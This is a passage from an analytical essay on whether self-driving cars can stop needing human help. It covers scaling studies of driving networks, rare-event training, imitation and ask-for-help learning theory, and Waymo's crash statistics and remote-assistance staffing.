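Their main piece of evidence is also wrong as stated. They write that, under the Chinchilla law for language models, error falls as a power of the data with an exponent below 0.1. Hoffmann and colleagues, who published that law in 2022, fitted this formula for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, or pieces of text:

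loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The exponent for data is 0.28, nearly three times the upper limit that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) had earlier found an exponent within that limit, 0.095, using a formula without the constant 1.69. At 0.1, cutting the error a hundredfold takes 10^20 times the data, by the Mobileye essay's calculation. At 0.28, cutting the part of the loss that depends on data a hundredfold takes about 14 million times the data. That is still far too much to collect, so Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's practical point partly holds.

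An exponent of 0.28 could not confirm their theory either, because it fits both their formula if β is about 2.3 and the memorizing learner if β is about 1.4. Choosing between them would require an independent measurement of β.

### What driving networks gain from more data

Several groups have measured how driving networks improve with scale, using two kinds of test. An open-loop test compares the network's planned or predicted paths with what people did in a recording. In a closed-loop test, the network drives in a simulator, where its mistakes affect what happens next.

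| Developer | Largest data set | Open-loop error | Closed-loop driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 447,000 hours | Falls as a power of computing, toward a floor | Failures fall in a similar way |
| NVIDIA | 8,192 hours | Falls roughly like data^−0.4, toward a floor | No improvement after 256 hours |
| Li Auto | 30,000 hours | Falls like data^−0.19 | No power law |

The Waymo results come from Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. They trained 84 networks to predict the movements of up to eight road users over the next 11 seconds. They then adapted the best ones to drive in 30-second simulations, and counted a run as a failure if the car collided or covered much more or less distance than the human driver had. Networks trained with more computing failed less often. This is the most encouraging of the three studies because it suggests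 that better prediction leads to better driving.

The curves reported by Baniodeh and colleagues level off toward a floor, though. If that floor were a real limit, more training of the same kind would never bring failures below it. They suspect that much of the floor comes from the limited data set, overlapping training examples and the sparse description of each scene given to the networks. Some of it must be real unpredictability, since nobody can always tell which way a pedestrian will turn. Some of the failures may also be harmless, such as driving more slowly than a person would. The computing budgets spanned a little more than two orders of magnitude, which they consider too narrow a range to establish a law for closed-loop driving.

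They also found that the best network for a given amount of computing was about 50 times smaller than the best language model for the same amount, and needed correspondingly more data. They suggest that one reason may be that networks need many examples to learn the less common kinds of driving.

Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a simple network on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving for *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025). By the end, its error was so close to the lowest it could reach that a further 5% improvement would have taken an estimated 273,000 more hours, or 33 times all the data they had. But a larger network matched the small one's best result with about 3,000 hours, so part of the apparent limit came from the small network. Their forecasts were also too optimistic. A curve fitted to runs of up to 2,048 hours predicted that about 4,800 hours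 would be enough to reach an accuracy that took 8,192.

The closed-loop results were much worse. On simulated highways with little traffic, the cars drove about a kilometer on average before leaving the road, and training on more than 256 hours of data didn't increase this distance. Zheng and colleagues saw a milder version of the same problem. Safety scores in their simulator rose quickly at first, then more slowly once the network had trained on between 200,000 and 700,000 examples. They caution that their open-loop and closed-loop tests didn't cover matching conditions.

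Later work has found more regular scaling curves for a related task, generating video of driving. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) describes a model whose largest version had a loss within 3.6% of a forecast made from models at most one-eighth its size. Such models can supply training scenes, though generating realistic video is not the same as driving safely.

None of these curves measures how often a car fails in rare situations. Nearly 92% of NVIDIA's data was simple lane keeping, so the average error mostly reflects how well the network does that. If a scene makes up a millionth of the data, the network could go from always failing at it to never failing without visibly changing the curve. The measurements neither confirm nor refute Mobileye's exponent for rare situations. They do undermine the plan of simply collecting more driving data, especially when the network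 stays the same size.

### Training on rare events directly

If common scenes outweigh rare ones in training, developers can show the network more of the rare ones. Liu and Feng identified the same problem in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), four years before Mobileye's essay. They divide training data into ordinary events, which on average contribute nothing to the direction of learning, and critical events, which contribute all of it. Under some further assumptions, they prove that leaving out the ordinary events reduces the variance of each update in proportion to how rare the critical ones are. If one event in a million is critical, the variance falls a millionfold, and reaching the same precision takes a millionth as many examples.

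The difficulty is knowing which events are critical. Liu and Feng point out that the training data has to include both crashes and near misses in which the car did the right thing, or the network can't learn what distinguishes the two.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to testing in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained the simulated traffic around a car to create dangerous situations, using only the critical moments from their training data. They weighted the results by how likely each situation was in normal traffic, as DNV's method does. This sped up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000, but the test still covers only the dangers that the simulator includes.

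Zheng and colleagues found that adding a relatively small number of examples of a rare scenario can substantially reduce a network's error on it. They took a type of lane change that their network handled badly and raised the number of examples from about 5,000 to 22,000, keeping the total at 2 million. The error on that scenario fell by a third. According to their power law, if they added data of every kind instead, cutting the average error by a third would take about eight times as much data, or some 14 million more examples. A second rare scenario started with 643 examples, and quadrupling them cut its error by about a quarter.

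Mobileye hopes to sell cars built with its own version of this approach. On the day it published the essay on slow learning, it announced two tools for solving the problem in *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026). Meteor searches for groups of related failures, and Genario generates artificial scenes of the same kind. The company therefore has an interest in portraying ordinary scaling as hopeless, particularly as some of its competitors rely on scaling. The announcement includes no measurements of how much the tools reduce failures.

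The method itself is sensible. In *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a network that misses people whose legs or head are hidden. Meteor proposes an explanation, then searches millions of hours of recordings for scenes matching "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood". If the network does worse than usual on these scenes, they go into its training data. In their model, making a scene a thousand times as common in training reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of a million.

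Targeting fixes dilution, but something still has to reveal each group of failures. If that takes one encounter on the road, the failure rate falls no faster than it would for a learner that memorized whole groups instead of single scenes. Meteor looks for recurring failures that a language model can describe, and Mobileye says it doesn't pursue one-off "black swan" events. Generating scenes in advance could reduce failures faster if a person or model predicts the right ones. *OpenLongTail* (2026) found that training on generated video of rare events made driving networks more robust in simulation, but that the benefit depended on how closely the source videos matched the test events.

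### Learning from the network's own mistakes

NVIDIA's simulated cars probably left the road because the network had seen few examples of how to get back into its lane, a problem that has little to do with rare events. It had learned from recordings of people, who rarely drift halfway out of their lane. After a small mistake, it was in a situation unlike its training data, where it was likely to make another.

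*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains how such mistakes accumulate. Suppose a network errs on a fraction ε of the situations that a human driver gets into, and a drive takes T decisions. The chance of a first mistake is up to about Tε, and as many as T decisions after it can also go wrong. The expected number of mistakes can therefore reach T²ε. With 1,000 decisions and an error rate of 1 in 10,000, that is 100 mistakes. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples the number.

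Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

1. Record an expert driving, and train a network to imitate the recordings.
2. Let the network drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain the network, and go back to step 2.

After enough rounds, at least one of the networks makes few mistakes in the situations that its own driving creates. Its expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most about uTε, plus a constant. Here T is the number of steps in the drive, ε is the error rate that the best available network can achieve on the situations collected, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert can always recover within a few steps, u is small and the limit on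 the extra cost grows only in proportion to T.

This is close to a mathematical model of the correction loop, and it supports Waymo's claim that a system needs experience of driving by itself. Its assumptions only partly fit driving. A driver can recover from drifting toward the edge of the lane, but not from hitting a pedestrian. After an irreversible mistake, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is then no better than for plain imitation. The expert also has to label every situation the network gets into, whereas a safety driver corrects it only when taking over. Engineers can label recordings later, but they may not notice every mistake.

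The first few networks must also be allowed to drive badly. That was acceptable in Ross and colleagues' tests, which included a kart-racing video game. To train a car for public roads, a developer needs a simulator or an attentive safety driver.

DAgger makes the training data match the situations the network encounters, including the ones it causes, but it doesn't solve the problem of the heavy tail of rare situations. A situation that arises once in a billion miles will still be missing from the data until the fleet encounters it, and the network may fail when that happens.

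### Learners that can answer "I don't know"

A car could survive such a situation without knowing what to do if it could recognize that it didn't know. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies learners that must meet this standard. For each question, the learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know", in which case it receives the right answer. A single wrong answer fails the entire run. The aim is to put an upper limit on how many times the learner will ever have to say "I don't know".

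In one example, a bar has one troublemaker and one peacemaker among its regular customers. A fight breaks out whenever the troublemaker is there without the peacemaker. The owner wants to predict fights from who is present, but doesn't know who the two are. With 20 customers there are more than a million possible groups, and an owner who only memorized results might have to ask about every one.

An owner who knows the form of the rule can do far better, because there are only 380 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker. The owner starts with a list of all 380 pairs and crosses off those that each result rules out. If every remaining pair implies the same result, the owner predicts it, and otherwise says "I don't know". The result that follows each "I don't know" rules out at least one pair, so the owner says it at most 379 times.

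This is a simple version of the optimists' argument. The number of questions depends on how many rules are possible, which can be far smaller than the number of situations. The limit holds whatever order the situations come in and however rare they are, so a heavy tail can delay some questions for decades but can't increase their number.

The guarantee assumes that the true rule is on the list. If the bar had a second troublemaker, the owner could rule out the wrong pairs, become certain, and then predict a quiet night when a fight was coming. When the situations are unrelated, no short list exists and the limit becomes the number of situations, so there is no limit if the supply of unrelated failure types is endless.

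Nobody has a short list of rules that is sure to include one for driving correctly. A neural network can represent an enormous number of rules, so a good one is more likely to be among them, but that number also makes the limit useless. The largest network in Waymo's study had 118 million parameters. Even if each parameter had only two possible settings, the list would have 2^118,000,000 entries.

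A learner that must never be wrong can also need to ask far more questions than one that may occasionally be wrong. Suppose it is safe to go only when certain conditions hold, and the learner has to find out which of 40 possible conditions matter. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes will make at most 41, while one that isn't could need to ask on the order of a million questions. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) studies learners that may make a few mistakes in return for asking fewer questions, though in driving one of those mistakes could kill somebody.

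### Asking a mentor before a catastrophe

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) comes closest to addressing whether a system can eventually stop needing a human. In its model, an agent faces a series of situations, and in each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Any action carries some chance of an irreparable catastrophe, and the agent never observes that chance. The agent should end up almost as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often.

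Their first result is that this is impossible in general. If the share of situations in which the agent asks the mentor for help tends to zero, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so an answer in one section doesn't help in another. An agent that asks too rarely never learns about most sections and has to guess in them.

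For example, with 10,000 sections, a million situations and 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the sections never get a question. If a wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and half that on average, an agent that guesses in those sections has only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout, because the small risks from its many guesses add up.

This is the purest form of the heavy-tail argument, because the sections are unrelated failure types. It is also a worst case, since real situations are usually related. The second result covers a mentor whose policy belongs to a known class that ordinary learning algorithms can learn. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for this case. As the run gets longer, the share of situations in which it asks for help tends to zero, and so does its added risk of catastrophe over the entire run. The algorithm mostly follows the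 policies that have agreed best with the mentor so far. It asks at random now and then, and also before taking any action that the mentor has not already chosen in a similar enough situation.

The table compares the assumptions behind this second result with driving.

| Assumption | Does driving meet it? |
|---|---|
| A mentor who is almost always safe answers in time | Often, with a safety driver. Less so with a remote assistant, who may answer late or wrongly |
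| The mentor follows one fixed policy from a known, learnable class | No. People disagree and change their minds, and nobody has defined such a class |
| No opponent chooses exact situations to trick the agent, or the class is especially easy to learn | Mostly, since few road users try to make a car fail |
| What is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one | Only if "similar" takes account of what matters for safety |
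| The agent can tell how different a situation is from those it has asked about | Uncertain, and probably the hardest to meet |

Even if driving met all of these, the guarantee would be very weak. Ignoring some slower-changing factors, the bound on the share of situations in which the agent asks for help falls like T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of situations and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe one. With one dimension, cutting that share tenfold takes a million times as many situations. With ten dimensions it takes 10^42 times as many, and a street scene surely needs more than ten. This is an upper limit, so a real system might stop needing help much sooner, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that within the life of a fleet.

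### Recognizing an unfamiliar situation

The last two assumptions in the table depend on how the car represents a scene. In a camera image, a pedestrian leaning on a stop sign looks much like a worker holding one, but the car should respond differently. A car that compared pixels would treat the second scene as familiar and drive on. To request help, it would need a representation in which a loose pole makes a big difference, and that might require prior knowledge of construction work.

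Recognizing unfamiliar scenes would be very valuable. If a car recognized 90% of the situations in which it would otherwise fail, and then stopped safely or got the right advice, it would gain a nine of reliability. Recognizing 99% would add two nines, which would otherwise take 10,000 times as much data if β is 2.

False alarms make this harder. Suppose that one scene in 100,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 99% of those but also flags 1% of familiar scenes. It then raises about 1,000 false alarms for every real one. A person who answers that many needless questions is likely to stop looking closely. Making the detector less sensitive reduces the false alarms but misses more of the unfamiliar scenes.

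The detector may also make the same mistakes as the car. If both learned from the same data, both could mistake a mirror-polished tank for open road. The scenes that a car recognizes as unfamiliar may therefore be the less dangerous ones, such as those with a strange object in plain view.

Public evidence on how often cars detect their own problems is limited and indirect. The disengagement reports and the school-bus incidents in Austin show that cars detect some problems and miss others, but not how often they miss them. The scaling studies from Waymo, NVIDIA and Li Auto measured how well networks predict and drive, but didn't test whether a network could detect that a scene was new to it.

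## How safe is safe enough, and how many miles it takes to show it

A car that sometimes fails to recognize an unfamiliar scene can still be safe enough to drive alone if it rarely does harm. Under premise 5, a developer can withdraw the supervisor long before the residual failure rate reaches zero, whether or not it ever would. But someone has to choose a tolerable rate and show that the cars are below it. The usual choice is the rate of human drivers, who cause so few deaths per mile that the comparison takes hundreds of millions of miles.

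### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death, and the true chance of a death is p per mile. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n, or very nearly e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if p were higher than 3/n, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. Statisticians say with 95% confidence that p is at most 3/n, and call this the rule of three.

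In their 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. Showing that it was 20% safer would take about 5 billion miles, because researchers would have to distinguish about 43 deaths from the 54 that human drivers would have had. The fleets of 2016 would have needed decades or centuries to drive that far, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove a car safe before its release.

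By Waymo's count, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. At more than 4 million miles a week, they must have passed 275 million in July. But they drove most of those miles serving customers, after Waymo had already removed the driver. When Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, it had driven a little over 20 million test miles, mostly with safety drivers. Even with no deaths over that distance, Waymo could have shown only that its death rate was below about 14 times the human rate. It had to base its decision on other evidence and could only use the mileage to confirm it later.

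Tesla is much further from an answer. If its 10 million unsupervised miles have included no deaths, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 30 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 25 times the current American average.

### Deaths in crashes with driverless cars

Waymo cars have been involved in fatal crashes. On January 19, 2025, a driver in San Francisco hit a stopped Waymo car from behind at high speed, causing a six-car pileup that killed one person (SegmentFault). That September in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car that was slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian (Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*). Another car then struck the fallen rider and drove away (Boing Boing, 2025). In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo car in the opposite lane, and he died (CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing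 him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

Waymo's car seems to have done little wrong in any of these crashes, but leaving them out would make the comparison unfair, because the human death rate also includes people killed when someone else hit their car.

The units must also match. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate counts one death, but both cars were in a fatal crash. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that human drivers in the areas where Waymo operated between 2021 and 2024 were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026. If the crashes in San Francisco and Tempe were the only two, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 6% chance of two or fewer. This is encouraging but falls just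 short of the usual standard of proof, and Waymo says it has too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths.

### Waymo's injury record

Injuries are common enough to give much firmer results. The table uses Waymo's figures through June 2026. The ranges reflect only chance variation in the number of Waymo's crashes.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% range |
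|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo counts its own crashes using reports that federal regulators require, and includes them regardless of fault. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes and mileage from the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because about 32% of them go unreported to the police. It doesn't make this correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

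The reduction in serious crashes has grown with each update, from 92% at 170 million miles in Waymo's account to 94% at 220 million (Waymo (2026)) and now 95%. All three percentages are consistent with a total of three serious crashes. The fleet apparently drove another 100 million miles without a serious crash, a distance over which human drivers would have had about 21. However, Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has the police report, so the latest crash count may still rise.

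Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes, 88 of 183, are rear-end collisions, usually with the Waymo in front. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 injury or airbag crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. The correction loop can train a car to brake more gently or stop in better places, but it can't make the driver behind pay attention. Waymo's crash rate would therefore stay above zero even if its software never failed.

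### Checks by outsiders

A peer-reviewed paper covering Waymo's first 56.7 million miles reported 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, but its authors work for Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) recounts a study in which the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. The study found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for drivers in general and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

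Teoh and his colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, read accounts of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of them to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%. Crashes with injuries were 81% less common.

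Some of that reduction in injuries occurred because almost half of the 64 cars had nobody inside, and crashes involving empty cars injured people less often. If those crashes had injured people as often as crashes involving occupied cars, the reduction would be about 74%.

The choice of human benchmark matters more. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, since Waymo weights its figure toward the busy streets where it operates and the IIHS figure covers a wider urban area. Waymo's rate in the city, 0.67, is 90% below the higher benchmark but only 47% below the lower one. The lower one is probably too generous to human drivers, but the gap shows that the uncertainty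 is larger than the ranges in the table suggest. Waymo's rate is below both benchmarks, so the uncertainty is about how much safer the cars are.

Nobody can run the same check on Waymo's competitors. Federal crash reports don't include mileage. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues write in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that only Waymo has published enough data for a rigorous analysis. Even the IIHS study relied on Waymo's own mileage. David Harkey, the institute's president, called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but said the current data collection system couldn't keep track of a large expansion (IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)).

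### What a good average leaves open

When a type of failure has never happened in Waymo's 271 million miles, we can conclude from the rule of three only that it happens less than about once in 90 million miles. If the same cars drove all 3.3 trillion miles that Americans drive each year, a failure at that rate would happen about 100 times a day.

Rare failures can also change the average if they are severe enough. Suppose that once in a billion miles, a fault that affects many cars at once kills ten people, for instance by blocking the roads out of a wildfire. That would add one death per 100 million miles, nearly the current rate on American roads. Yet there is a 76% chance that no such fault would have occurred in the 271 million miles recorded so far.

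In the early 1990s, the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined how far testing can support claims about extremely rare failures. As Zhao and colleagues explain, they described a requirement as "ultra-high reliability" if no feasible amount of failure-free testing could by itself show that a system meets it. This is because, if every failure rate seems equally plausible at the outset, a system that has run n miles without failing has only an even chance of running another n without failing. Being nearly sure about the next billion miles therefore requires many billions of failure-free miles, or some other reason for confidence.

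For cars, the target might be a death rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers. Under the rule of three, showing this would take 27.5 billion miles without a death, or more than 130 years at Waymo's current pace. A developer might well build a car that safe but be unable to prove it from mileage.

### Adding other evidence

Zhao, Strigini and their co-authors use conservative Bayesian inference to combine road miles with other evidence. An assessor states only a limited belief, such as being 90% confident before road testing that the cars are at least a hundred times safer than human drivers. Many sets of more detailed beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

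In this example, the most pessimistic assumption is that the other 10% of the probability lies just above the human death rate. Cars in that range fail the requirement but can still drive a long way without killing anyone. The odds that the fleet meets the requirement start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Driving n miles without a death multiplies the odds by about e^(pn), where p is the human death rate per mile. Multiplying them by the required 19/9 takes 69 million miles, instead of RAND's 275 million. An assessor who started with only 10% confidence would need 476 million.

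A single death greatly increases the number of miles needed. With the same initial 90% confidence, showing a rate of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles takes about 186 million miles if there have been no deaths, but 3.9 billion if there has been one. Cars a hundred times safer than people would hardly ever have killed anyone so early, so the death is strong evidence for the pessimistic alternative. This gives companies a strong incentive to argue that a death was somebody else's fault.

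The initial confidence also needs a basis. Zhao and colleagues suggest a separate, fairly simple safety system, perhaps one that stops the car, which engineers could verify by conventional methods. This would help with many failures, but not if the safety system also missed the obstacle. Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of a driver. It reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the cars would avoid the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers cause, but it doesn't cover new kinds that only a driverless car might cause.

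Poor records can also undermine the calculation. Software that decides when a car must brake can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a real danger, but a log might record a failure without specifying which kind. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that using such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to be cautious.

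A developer can also limit the risk while the evidence is coming in. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a fleet starts small and each period without an accident supports a slightly larger next step. At each step, the developer needs confidence only about the next stretch of driving, which takes far fewer miles than proving the final death rate. Waymo has expanded in a similar way, and this approach is the most practical answer to RAND's problem. It works less well if moving to a new city introduces new types of failure.

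### Each release changes the car

All these calculations treat the fleet as one unchanging system, but the correction loop keeps replacing the software. Waymo's 271 million miles combine many releases, and the current release has driven only a fraction of those miles. Waymo defends combining them because splitting the data by release would leave too few crashes to analyze, and points out that researchers do the same with other safety technology. The combined data shows how much harm the service has prevented, but it doesn't establish whether the current release is safe.

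Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of an earlier version's driving record can count towards a new version's. Suppose the earlier version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim in the example above. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs another 19 million, which would take Waymo about five weeks. At 80% confidence, it needs 170 million, which would take about ten months, and Waymo would probably have replaced the new version by then.

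The remaining doubt is reasonable. A release meant to improve Waymo's cars led them to pass school buses in Austin, and the error barely affected the injury statistics.

Waymo can still check within a few months that a new version isn't causing serious injuries as often as people do. If a version drives 40 million miles in ten weeks with no serious-injury crash, the rule of three puts its rate of such crashes at least 65% below Waymo's human benchmark. The company can't do the same for deaths, let alone for failures that occur once in a billion miles. For those it has to rely on simulation, replaying old failures, and near-miss estimates based on extreme value theory.

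### Whether a better average is enough

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* presents research by Kalra and her colleague David Groves. They argued for putting automated cars on the road once the cars are somewhat safer than the average driver, because human drivers keep killing people while developers work toward near-perfect cars.

Their argument depends on how early deployment affects when much safer cars arrive, as a rough calculation shows. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If automated cars drove a tenth of all miles and were 10% safer than people, they would save 400 lives a year. Waiting ten years for cars that were 90% safer would therefore lead to 4,000 more deaths. After that, the better cars would save 3,600 lives a year under either policy, provided that they arrived at the same time. If early deployment sped up the correction loop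 and brought them forward by a year, it would save another 3,200 lives. But if an early disaster delayed them by more than 15 months, waiting would have saved more lives.

Such a disaster is plausible. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and in 2023 a Cruise car dragged one. Teoh and colleagues note that these two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down the programs involved. But the case for deployment is much stronger for Waymo than for a car that is 10% safer, because there is less to gain by waiting when a car already prevents most injuries.

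Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that current definitions of safety are too narrow for driverless cars. They object to using the average as the only test, partly because a fair human baseline is hard to find. They also list risk transfer as a problem, because a lower total can hide risk that has moved from one group to another. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. A car that stops in front of a fire engine may protect its passenger and endanger someone in a burning building. None of the incidents definitely led to injury, but crash statistics wouldn't include such a delay even if it had caused one.

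Eleven of the 74 incidents took place around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. Koopman and Widen see this as an unfair burden on people who were already at risk. The number alone doesn't prove that, because the district has some of the city's busiest emergency services and would be expected to have more incidents even if robotaxis were spread evenly. But more incidents are harmful in a place that needs ambulances most, whatever the reason for them.

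They also argue that a good average does not excuse breaking the law repeatedly. Nobody would let a surgeon operate drunk on Fridays, even one with excellent overall results. American regulators take a similar view of vehicle defects. When one company recalled software that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, the repeated behavior itself counted as the defect, and regulators had not first required anyone to weigh it against lives saved elsewhere.

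This objection is a persuasive reason to fix or restrict particular behavior, but a weaker reason to take a whole fleet off the road. If Waymo had suspended its service everywhere because its cars passed stopped school buses, its passengers would have gone back to human drivers, who also pass them and injure more people. Kalra and Groves's argument is a reason to avoid a full suspension, but it is compatible with making Waymo stop for the buses, since people can have the other benefits without accepting an avoidable danger to children.

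The average also applies only to the places it covers. Waymo's comparison is limited to surface streets because its cars have driven too few freeway miles for a comparison there. In November, California barred the cars from freeways, where they have no such safety record, but let them keep operating on other roads, where their record is strong.

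## The human work that remains when the driver is gone

Waymo's injury record is good enough to justify taking the driver out of the car, at least on surface streets, but people still help its cars day and night. Premise 6 is that no other human work remains once the supervisor is gone, and no driverless service meets that condition today. The remaining work may be something any finished machine requires or something the software can't yet do, and the amount of it may be shrinking or growing.

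### What a lift still needs

Four kinds of people do work that a self-driving car might one day make unnecessary. The table compares them with the people who look after a lift, which most of us would call fully automatic.

| Role | Work for a self-driving car | Nearest equivalent for a lift |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor in the car | Watches the road and takes over | The lift operator, a job that has almost vanished |
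| Remote adviser | Answers the car's questions from a distance | None |
| Incident responder | Deals with crashes, police and stuck cars | Whoever answers the emergency button, and the technician who comes |
| Engineer or labeler | Finds the causes of failures and makes the fixes | The manufacturer's engineers and the safety inspector |

The table leaves out cleaners, mechanics and the staff who charge the cars, because a taxi with a human driver needs them too.

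A useful test of whether a system needs no human is what happens when nobody answers the emergency button. Asking whether it ever requires human work is less useful, because even a lift or a traffic light would fail that test. When a lift gets stuck, its brakes hold it in place, and the people inside may be frightened but are in little danger. They need someone to get them out, but they don't depend on anyone to keep them alive for the next ten minutes.

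By this test, a car needs no human only when it can drive without the supervisor and without any remote adviser whose answer could cause or prevent a crash. It can still rely on incident responders if it can wait for them safely, and on engineers if it is safe enough to drive until they finish the next release.

The test is harder for a car to pass than for a lift. A stuck lift blocks only its own shaft, and the person who answers its emergency button never decides whether the doors may open onto an empty shaft. A stuck car can block a fire engine, and a remote adviser can tell the car to drive on.

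### Seventy people for three thousand cars

In February 2026, Senator Markey asked seven companies how people remotely help their vehicles. Waymo's reply, in the same file as Interiano's letter for Aurora, describes a system in which nobody watches any particular car. When the software finds a situation ambiguous, it sends a question to an agent from a pool who has the right certificate. The questions range from whether a passenger has left a mess to requests for a path around an obstacle.

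The software keeps control of the car while it waits for an agent's answer, and it can reject that answer. According to Waymo's letter, the software resolves the "vast majority" of its questions before an agent replies. A typical exchange lasts seconds. A senior group called the Event Response Team handles collisions, police officers and tow trucks.

Waymo's agents can't drive the cars. The company has built a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February it had used it only in training. Tesla's operators have more control and, as a last resort, can take over a stopped car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

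Waymo published its staffing figures the same day in *Advice, not control* (2026). About 70 agents, including the Event Response Team, were on duty worldwide at any time. The fleet of 3,000 vehicles drove more than 4 million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week.

This works out to one agent for about 43 vehicles. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so each agent-hour covers about 340 miles and 34 rides. If a taxi averages 15 miles per hour while moving, one agent-hour replaces nearly 23 hours at the wheel, and about 96% of the driving labor is gone. Nobody could steer 43 cars at once, which should rule out the idea that people secretly steer Waymo's cars. Still, keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes about 300 employees working 40 hours a week. About half of the agents are in the Philippines.

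Chinese companies have reported lower ratios. Human Progress quotes an industry newsletter saying that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles. Pony.ai reported 20 vehicles per operator in early 2025 and hoped to reach 30 by the end of the year. These ratios are a poor measure of how well the cars drive, because the old Chinese ratio was a legal minimum and operators at different companies do different jobs.

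When Tesla started its taxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the passenger seat and could stop the car. Tesla's letter describes the service as "fully autonomous" from that month and doesn't mention these safety monitors. But they were still supervising the car, because they watched the road and could intervene. Tesla didn't reach the stage Waymo had reached years earlier until it began sending cars out without monitors.

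### How often the cars need help

All seven companies refused to say how often people intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo treated the rate as a trade secret, saying only that improvements to its software had "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile and that it expected the decline to continue.

Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars in California made 161,824 remote assistance stops in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles (about one every 200 miles). The rate was unchanged from the second quarter, but the cars drove 18% more miles, so the number of stops rose by roughly 24,000.

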